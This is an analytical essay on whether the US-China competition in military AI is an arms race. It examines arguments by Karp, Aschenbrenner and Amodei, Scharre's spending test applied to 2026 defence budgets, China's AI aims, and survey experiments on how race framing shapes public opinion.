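In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than Aschenbrenner's evidence. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, and the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's finding that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. That finding covers a range of technologies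 and does not show that China had a crash programme for AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, called the evidence "threadbare" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Karp, told Reuters that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, which is a reason to want AGI first but not evidence about what China is doing.

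### What AI would do in a war

Karp's claim about deterrence does not depend on AGI. He quotes the game theorist Thomas Schelling: "the power to hurt is bargaining power". If an enemy expects American software to find and destroy its forces quickly, it has less reason to attack. Palantir already sells software for choosing targets and planning missions. According to Fortune (2024), Karp said that nuclear deterrence had weakened because the West was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons while its adversaries might. He thought the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran at once, and he wanted the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons at full speed. By April 2026, Karp and Zamiska were announcing the end of the atomic age and "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." in *The Technological Republic, in brief*.

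Schelling also wrote that violence must be anticipated if it is to coerce anyone, and enemies can't easily judge the quality of military software. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show how well a targeting program works. The United States could demonstrate its software in exercises or wars, but its enemies would then learn how to counter it. AI may well strengthen deterrence where it makes forces visibly better, but it is much less clear that it could replace nuclear weapons, whose effects everybody understands.

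Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had a lead of that size over Iraq. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in superintelligence could even disable a rival's nuclear forces, by using better sensors to find submarines and tiny drones to sabotage launchers.

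Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares AI to a nation of 100 million geniuses in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He imagines 10 million of them designing weapons, 10 million planning strategy and 10 million working on drone manufacture. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

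Both comparisons are between weapons that armies already had. New designs need factories, testing and trained crews, and these may not speed up as much as research does. If the leader needs five years to field what its AI invents, its rival has five years to steal the better designs, prepare countermeasures or attack. Aschenbrenner concedes that such obstacles exist, but replies that robots would speed up the factories too, and that some of the most useful weapons, such as superhuman hacking, need no factories.

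Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the countermeasures Fearon and others rely on would work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, so it still matters who has such AI. He is not certain that nuclear deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. It is reasonable to prepare for a disaster on this scale even if it is uncertain. But the critics say the same about losing control of AI, and a country that hurries to avoid one disaster may make the other more likely.

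### Whether holding back means losing

In his January essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stops, others will build the same systems nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian countries will carry on, and nobody can make them stop. Schmidt likewise argued in 2023 that a pause would only help China.

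Aschenbrenner explains why he would not trust a treaty either. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. A treaty against superintelligence would be more like one that cut both arsenals to zero, because a small secret project could give one side complete dominance. Each side would know that the other was tempted to cheat. If a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors might not find the project in time.

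This reasoning assumes that a government that cheats can control what it builds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, does not believe that anyone could, so the disagreement is about engineering as much as about China. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls a race by the democracies to AGI "fundamentally flawed" and bad for American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If he is right, a government would have little to gain by cheating.

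Even if Amodei is right about AGI, some kinds of restraint may still work. He thinks a treaty against AI-assisted biological weapons has some chance, because dictators do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons. A limit is easier to keep when breaking it brings little advantage, so the case against a general halt still allows for many narrower agreements.

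Some of those who want America to win also oppose rushing to build superintelligence. Alexandr Wang had argued since at least 2023 that the American armed forces should adopt AI faster and use their data better to train it. In March 2025, two months after his "AI War" advertisement, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, writing that China would probably try to sabotage an American project to build something that could dominate it.

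### Speed, or time to be careful

Karp, Wang and the 2021 commission mainly want armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and the 2024 commission wanted the country to reach AGI first. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also want AI for defence, but much of their case is that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead. The two groups are easy to confuse because they can support the same export controls and military contracts.

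In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and deny its adversaries advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported it and its promotion of democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than facing a superior opponent alone.

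By 2026 he had added that coalition members would supply each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence, and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. He also said export controls would give them a "buffer" of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. In its scenarios for the rivalry in 2028, Anthropic says the democracies already lead in computing power and that their task is largely to avoid squandering that lead.

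Aschenbrenner gives the example of developers who find, in the middle of a rapid advance, that they need six months to make their systems safe. With a two-year lead they could take the time and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead they would fall four months behind, so they would probably skip the safety work. Once it was clear that America would win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for China accepting limits on superintelligence.

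The sum is right, but a laboratory also has to consider its competitors at home. If one American company is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of another American company, it cannot take six months to be careful without losing its place. A national lead therefore allows little caution unless a law holds both companies back. Amodei accepts this and wants a common legal framework for companies in the democracies. In January 2026 he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules and export controls that Anthropic had asked for. By June he was more hopeful. He welcomed an executive order from President Trump as a small step, and proposed that outside experts test powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones.

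A lead must also exist before anyone can use it. If the 2024 commission was right that the two countries were about even, a faster American programme would have produced the tight race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

China's likely response is another difficulty. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the June proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing", because the democracies would wall themselves off from everyone else. Amodei answers that any country that met the standards could join. But a party that rules by surveillance and censorship might see those standards as a demand to give up power. Beijing would find Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference easier to accept, though it would leave the Chinese people under the kind of dictatorship he most fears.

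### Whom to trust with it

Schmidt and Work called the contest "a values competition" and described China's domestic use of AI as a chilling precedent. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could make a dictatorship permanent because robots would obey orders, while the soldiers and police that past dictators needed sometimes refused or joined a coup. He cites the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of a free Hong Kong as evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party uses its power.

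Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and that he trusts free societies because they can discover and correct their mistakes. His argument therefore does not rest only on the claim that Western values are better. Karp and Zamiska are less cautious, writing that some cultures have produced wonders while others have proven "regressive and harmful". Their claim is much more open to Kerry McInerney's charge that race rhetoric relies on stereotypes, and the case for democracy can be made without it.

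But obedient machines would remove the same protection in a democracy, where soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order. Amodei ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those most likely to misuse powerful AI, and he notes that some of their safeguards are already eroding. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own citizens. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over similar limits in 2026. In June Amodei also called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. For their use abroad, he would require oversight by courts and legislatures, perhaps with an "off switch" controlled by judges or a legal panel.

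A critic in Current Affairs writes that Amodei is refining this terrible power and handing it to "the world's most lethal military machine", and finds his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. Amodei can reply that he is comparing democracies with autocracies. A democracy with weakened courts still has courts, and voters can remove its leaders. This is a good reason to prefer that a democracy be ahead, but it doesn't justify delivering the weapons before the safeguards exist, and most of his safeguards were still proposals in June 2026.

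### The duty to help

Karp argues that the United States made Silicon Valley's rise possible and that the Valley's engineers therefore owe the country something. In 2023 he complained that many of them would build algorithms to place advertisements but not software for the Marines. The 2026 text refers to a "moral debt" and an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, reported that Palantir's post of the text had drawn 32 million views. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote that American AI laboratories "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military".

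An engineer who owes something to the country can meet that obligation without building weapons, for example by improving vaccines or the electricity grid. A critic of Karp in Common Dreams asks why the best technical minds should not work on something else. It is also harder to argue that the many AI researchers in America who grew up and trained elsewhere have this obligation. Schmidt and Work wanted a better immigration system to attract more of them.

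Karp's stronger argument is the example of a Marine who asks for a better rifle. He and Zamiska think that the country should go on debating whether to use force abroad, but that the debate should not affect how it equips the people it sends. Most citizens accept something like this when they pay taxes for an army whose wars they may oppose. But an engineer who would gladly help defend Taiwan cannot take the software back if a president uses it for an invasion. Americans have also been free to decline military service since conscription ended in 1973, and it is not obvious why engineers should have less choice. Karp and Zamiska would at least be consistent in denying engineers that choice, because they want the country to consider making everyone share the risk of the next war.

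Defenders also say that refusing to build military AI achieves nothing. Karp and Zamiska take it as settled that someone will build AI weapons, and ask only "who will build them and for what purpose". In 2018 Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested, and Palantir took on the work. On this view, the protesters did not stop the project and lost any say in how others built it. If the most careful people refuse, the weapons will be worse.

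The argument that others will do the work if these researchers refuse is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country badly needs them. Schmidt and Work called the shortage of talent the government's greatest obstacle in adopting AI. If able people are that scarce, refusal does achieve something, because it slows the work or makes it more expensive. If anyone can replace them, their help adds little to the country's defence and their duty to give it is weak. Defenders can reply that the replacements are good enough to finish the weapon but not careful enough to make it safe. That may be true in some cases, but the Maven handover alone does not show it. They would have to show that Palantir was less careful than Google would have been, and that Google's engineers would have had real influence over how the Pentagon used the system.

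Karp has also warned that companies may not be free to refuse for long. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a conference in March 2026 that the government would nationalise AI if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into a project run by the government. If they are right, refusing the Pentagon would be risky because it might only postpone the work, but that risk would not make refusal wrong.

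## The view that the rivalry is real but is not an arms race

Some defence analysts accept that the United States and China are competing over military AI but think that "arms race" is an inaccurate description and that officials who believe it will make avoidable mistakes. They don't ask either country to stop competing. The best-known version of the argument, published in 2021, relies on spending figures that have since changed a great deal.

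### Scharre's spending test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre applied Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. He granted that the United States and China arguably met several of its conditions, since they have roughly comparable capabilities and each shapes its defence policy around the other. But he did not find spending that met Wallace's threshold of more than 10 percent annual growth after inflation. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre thought this was far too little to qualify. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so counting it would weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race.

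This argument has a gap. Wallace's threshold concerns growth, but Scharre argued from size because he had an estimate for only one country in one year, and a small budget can still double every year. Wallace also counted everything a state spends on its forces, while Scharre counted spending on a single technology.

### What can go wrong without an arms race

Scharre still worries about the competition, which he calls a security dilemma. One of his worries is that each side will automate more of its forces because the other might. This resembles what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey evolve against each other and neither gains. Stock markets have had a similar problem. Automated traders that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them that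 could halt a war in the same way.

He also fears that armed forces will deploy systems before testing them properly, because they think a rival is about to get ahead. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Government investigators found that, because of schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

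The Osprey shows that haste can kill, but the cause was a budget deadline, not fear of a rival. Scharre's claim that a perceived race would have the same effect is plausible, though this case does not prove it. He has better evidence that the Pentagon was poorly prepared for the problem. In a 2019 review ordered by Congress, the RAND Corporation found the department's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". A slow bureaucracy also offers little protection against haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

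Scharre wants the United States to keep developing military AI, but to test it rigorously, talk openly about its dangers and stop claiming that there is an arms race. He suspects that officials avoid discussing the dangers partly because they fear that doing so would lead AI engineers to refuse to work with the military. If so, race talk may also leave researchers less well informed about the work they are asked to do, an effect that the critics' four-step account omits.

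### Whether AI is something countries can race for

In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in 2018, Elsa Kania argued that AI is not a weapon or even a single technology. The term covers many techniques, which armed forces use to sort through drone video, defend computer networks and predict when equipment will fail. Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". James Lewis of CEPA adds that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story about who is ahead. He points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet also changed a great deal.

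These writers are right about AI as a whole, but less so about the AI that armies buy. Kania thought in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons were "hardly imminent". According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), Ukraine had drones by July 2026 that could lock onto a moving target and strike it without further help from a pilot, although Ukraine insists that a human confirms each strike. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were involved in making AI-powered drones. A government that orders such drones in bulk because its enemy has them is building up arms in the ordinary sense.

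Kania's other main point was that American and Chinese researchers and companies worked together extensively, which rivals in an arms race do not usually do. She concluded that a technology that companies develop in the open spreads too easily for most bans to work, which the signatories of the 2015 letter would not have liked. She preferred shared testing standards and fail-safes. As a precedent, she cited the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission, which the United States developed during the Cold War and later shared openly.

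Cooperation has since become more one-sided. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) reports that American companies have pulled back from sharing their most advanced research, and that several have documented large-scale Chinese efforts to train models on the outputs of American ones. But Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which had no equivalent in the race to build battleships. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have overtaken those of American models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on a model from Alibaba.

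Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what countries were supposed to be racing toward. Machine learning has uses ranging from recognising objects in photographs to composing symphonies, and they could not see what it would mean for a country to win at all of them. They wanted the United States to lead, and to stay ahead of its rivals in military AI, but they did not want military uses to dominate its AI policy. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) similarly argued that talk of an arms race had drawn American officials toward military uses while China's plans were much broader.

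Some would answer Pascal and Hwang's objection by saying that AGI is the finish line, but the objection also has a weakness that does not depend on AGI. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line, and Wallace's definition does not require one. Their argument is a good one against imagining a sprint that somebody wins, but two states can build up weapons against each other for decades without any agreed end.

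Späth thinks most countries have no need to race, because they can get good enough AI without building the most advanced models themselves. But he considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. His own evidence makes that doubtful, because he finds that freely available models consistently catch up with the best ones within months, and a lead that short is a poor basis for permanent dominance. He expects companies to try harder to protect their best models, however, so the gap could widen.

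### The test on 2026 figures

Wallace's test is easier to apply to total military spending than to AI, because both governments publish a total. According to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, China's official defence budget rose by 7 percent in 2026, to 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion. The previous year's rise was slightly larger, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). CSIS also gives inflation-adjusted figures, which show Chinese spending rising from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025. That is a little over 7 percent a year, above the 4 or 5 percent Wallace considered normal but below his threshold for an arms race.

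China's official budget leaves out some military research and parts of the space programme, and the Pentagon thinks real spending may be 32 to 63 percent higher. Hidden spending raises the growth rate used in the test only if it grows faster than the official budget. The hidden share has probably shrunk, since in 2002 the Pentagon thought China's real spending might be four times the official figure.

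American military spending has been more erratic. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) puts the regular budget at around $850 billion in 2025 and $901 billion in 2026. Congress also provided $151.5 billion in one-off money, which the administration's *Budget 2027* counts toward 2026. With that money included, the 2026 increase was far above 10 percent. For 2027 the administration asked for $1.5 trillion, 44 percent more than the 2026 total.

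The Pentagon is unlikely to get the full $1.5 trillion. $350 billion of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without votes from the other party. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). A few days later Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress had run out of time for it. *Coons: Congress ‘Out Of Time’ To Do Reconciliation* (Beinart, 2026) reports that Coons expected a final total closer to $1 trillion. Spending would be about 10 percent higher than in 2026 at $1.1 trillion, before adjusting for inflation, and almost unchanged at $1 trillion.

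American spending jumped in one year and may or may not jump again, while Chinese spending has grown at about the same pace as before. Wallace counts a rivalry as an arms race only if both sides' spending jumps at the same time, which has not happened, and only if the rivalry is the cause. Senate appropriators cite China as a threat, but they also cite Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Rogers said Venezuela and Iran had left a shortfall in the defence budget.

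Spending on military AI is harder to measure. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives its request for computing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows what senators proposed in November 2026. The table compares these figures with the estimate Scharre used.

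| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 billion | AI research and development | Outside estimate |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems | Pentagon request |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group: drones and autonomy | Pentagon request |
| 2027 | $29.5 billion | "AI Arsenal": data centres and supercomputers | Pentagon request |
| 2027 | $6.2 billion | Drones and defences against them | Senate proposal |

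The Pentagon's 2027 requests look like an arms race. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group finds and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested about 240 times as much for 2027. That request and the one for the AI Arsenal total some $84 billion, or nearly 6 percent of the Pentagon's proposed budget, compared with Scharre's figure of 0.7 percent.

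But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that all but $1 billion of DAWG's money was to come from the reconciliation bill. Senators instead proposed an extra $3 billion for the group in the regular budget, which is still 13 times what it had in 2026.

The rows also measure different things. The drone money pays for airframes and for supplying troops under attack as well as for AI, and some of the computing money pays for buildings. Taken as a rough comparison, a rise from $5 billion in 2020 to $13.4 billion in 2026 is about 18 percent a year before inflation, well above Wallace's threshold. But the threshold may be a poor test here, because spending on a new technology starts from almost nothing and usually grows fast, and Wallace did not want to count ordinary modernisation as an arms race. The share of the budget is a better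 guide, and $13.4 billion was between 1 and 2 percent of American military spending in 2026.

Beijing reveals little about how it divides its military budget, so outsiders can't properly apply the test to Chinese military AI. Around the time Scharre wrote, *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*, a magazine report on a Georgetown University study, put Chinese military investment in AI on a par with the Pentagon's. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) notes that researchers at the same university have since reviewed thousands of requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but not its overall AI budget.

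Scharre's verdict still holds, but more narrowly than in 2021, when the Pentagon was not spending arms-race sums on AI. By 2026 it was asking for them, and the main obstacle was a dispute about how to pay. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee wanted steady yearly increases instead of "one-time infusions of cash", but did not object that the department wanted too many drones. If Congress does approve tens of billions of dollars for autonomous weapons, and Chinese spending on them turns out to have risen as steeply, the two countries could have an arms race in that class of weapon even while their total budgets fail Wallace's test. The cause would still be open to argument, since officials explained the drone request by pointing to the war in Ukraine.

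Spending may also be a poor measure of competition in software. Späth reports that in testing, a team of 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pascal and Hwang had expected AI to improve existing forces only incrementally for the foreseeable future, a forecast that now looks wrong. If AI lets an army do the same work with a hundredth of the staff, two rivals could compete fiercely without either increasing its budget very fast.

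### What China is trying to achieve

The name "arms race" also implies something about motives. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. The 2017 plan and the more recent AI Plus Initiative aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. These machines are also a key target of a new $138 billion state venture-capital fund.

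Company spending fits this view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If China were trying to reach AGI first by building the largest data centres, it would be far behind.

China's spending does not show whether Beijing wants AGI, because China might spend the same way if it wanted AGI but could not get the chips. Chan himself attributes the Chinese emphasis on cheap, efficient models partly to American export controls and a shortage of capital. The official plans are better evidence than the spending, since a government short of chips could still announce that AGI was its goal. But governments don't always publish their most sensitive aims, and some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI.

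There is also evidence that China's aims are partly military. Chan says that its military and security agencies have long sought AI for defence and attack, which agrees with the Chinese doctrine that defenders of the arms-race frame cite. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, notes that the State Council promised more money for AI in the same 2026 document that raised the defence budget. It adds that military spending is set to grow faster than the economy, which has an official growth target of 4.5 percent. FDD's *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) cites the Pentagon's finding that China's armed forces are relying more on AI.

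None of this conflicts with Chan's account, because a government can want AI in both its factories and its drones. The two aims are hard to separate because the technology is dual-use. A robotics industry that the state builds up for car plants could also supply the army. The evidence does count against two simpler views, that China is sprinting toward AGI and that it wants AI only for economic growth.

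China's effort to make its own chips is the closest it comes to the behaviour that the arms-race frame predicts. Chan describes the effort as a "Manhattan Project-like program", and the new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. China had wanted a strong chip industry for decades and set ambitious targets in 2014. But in Chan's account, two rounds of American restrictions, first under President Trump and then in 2022 and 2023 under President Biden, intensified the effort and led Chinese leaders to seek self-sufficiency in the entire supply chain. This is good evidence of a security dilemma but weaker evidence that the words "arms race" did any harm, because Beijing would probably have reacted to the loss of its chip supply whatever Washington had called the competition.

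## Does calling AI an arms race change what the public wants?

Beijing would probably have reacted to chip controls whatever they were called, but voters know the rivalry mostly through the words politicians and journalists use. If calling AI an arms race has an effect of its own, it should show up in public opinion. Critics expect the phrase to make people favour winning over caution. Pollsters and political scientists have asked many related questions, but few that isolate the effect of the wording.

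### An experiment in which everyone heard about the race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closest to testing this in an experiment they published in 2019 for GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command.

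One group read nothing more, and the others each read a short news article. The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. Another warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk. The "common humanity" article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

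All four groups then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research or common safety standards.

On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Reading a nationalist article or one about common humanity made little difference to either answer. The article about the risks of a race cut agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely than the others to treat the two policies as alternatives.

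It is not clear what the 27 percent measures. GovAI's appendix shows that the articles did not change how many people answered "don't know", and gives the correlation between the two answers in each group, but has no table of the articles' effects. If half of the control group agreed with more military investment, a fall of 27 percentage points would leave 23 percent agreeing, while a fall of 27 percent would leave about 37 percent. The figure might also be a shift of 0.27 points on a five-point scale, since the appendix gives several of the survey's other results in scale points. That would be a modest change, equivalent to about one reader in four moving one step toward disagreement. In groups of about 500 people, any of these changes would probably be too large to attribute to chance.

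Oddly, Musk's article worked and Hawking's did not, although both warned of war. Zhang and Dafoe think a message has to explain the trade-off between policies. A reader who has just been urged to use AI for everyone's good may not connect that with the defence budget.

A more serious problem is that every group in the experiment was told about an arms race. Even the control group read the opening sentence, and both statements mentioned the race again. The experiment therefore measures how an additional argument affects people who have just been told that a race is beginning, but it can't measure the effect of the frame itself. The nationalist article may have had little effect because it added little to what everyone had already read. It may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. If answers are counted only as agreement or not, the margin of error on the difference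 between two groups of 500 is about six percentage points.

Still, the result suggests that talk of an arms race doesn't always help the case for weapons. The one article that clearly changed people's minds also described an arms race, and it made them less willing to pay for military AI. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons had used the phrase to argue against such weapons.

### When another country builds the weapons first

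A 2025 Gallup poll seems to show a large effect in the other direction. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May, and that strong support doubled, from about 12 to 25 percent. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup asked about other countries in general.

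Gallup's two questions differ in what other countries have done, not just in wording, so the 14-point rise is not a framing effect. Like a state in a trust dilemma, a person can reasonably oppose autonomous weapons while nobody has them and support them once an enemy does.

The poll matters to the critics' argument, though, because most people can't observe a foreign weapons programme and must rely on what others tell them. When a politician announces that China is already building autonomous weapons, a listener who believes it will judge such weapons under the conditions of Gallup's second question rather than its first. The claim is relevant information if true, but if it is false or exaggerated, the politician has gained support for weapons that the listener would otherwise have opposed. Many Americans were ready to believe such a claim, since 87 percent told Gallup that foreign governments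 were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, tested the effect of this kind of information in an experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans. People became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The effect of allies is harder to explain by fear, since their weapons pose little threat. People may instead infer that the weapons are useful, or that respectable countries consider them acceptable. Learning about competition from other countries did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. As in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, many people seem to see no contradiction between building the weapons and negotiating about them.

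The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, later asked a version of her question with extra conditions. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a blog post about his paper, Carpenter pointed out that he had asked people to assume that American troops would be protected and that the weapons would work better than the alternatives. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that support rises when people hear that the weapons are more necessary, and that this fits decades of research on how political leaders frame issues. But his conditions contained large assumptions, which give anyone who accepts them a new reason to support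 the weapons as well as a new description of them.

The kind of enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some participants read about using autonomous weapons against a terrorist group, and others read about using them against an aggressive state. The type of enemy had no significant effect on support. This matters for the arms-race framing because an arms race needs a state as the enemy. But all the participants read about an enemy, and the result might have been different if some had not.

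### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of U.S. leadership from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose at least 6. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a competition the country must win.

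That conclusion is too strong, because respondents didn't have to weigh leadership against other goals. Someone who gave leadership a 10 might have given safety a 10 as well. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that worries about China come from general views of the country rather than fears about AI. If so, talk of an AI race may draw on an existing rivalry more than it creates one. People who follow AI were no more worried than others, even though they have presumably heard more of that talk.

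Concern about China did not stop Americans from using Chinese AI either. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. Cheng (2026) argues in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support their own country's. DeepSeek's popularity suggests that these feelings are often weaker than curiosity about a free app.

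Pew Research Center asked a similar question in June 2026, almost a year after the White House had declared a race for global dominance. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all. Almost a year of official race talk had not persuaded most Americans that leading was very important. This doesn't show that enthusiasm had fallen since RAND's survey, because the questions differed and a 10 out of 10 is not equivalent to "extremely or very important."

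Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, while 12 percent thought the United States was ahead and a third were unsure. Zhang and Dafoe had earlier found a milder version of the same belief. In their survey, 45 percent of respondents rated Chinese AI research above average, compared with 36 percent for American research. They suggested that media stories about China catching up might be responsible. If many people already believe their country is behind and still don't consider the lead very important, telling them again that it is losing may not change their views much.

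Views differ widely from the averages by party and age. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent did, more than twice the share among those under 30. Republicans may have adopted the view from President Trump, or he may be telling them what they already thought. A single poll can't show which, but surveying the same people before and after his speeches could help.

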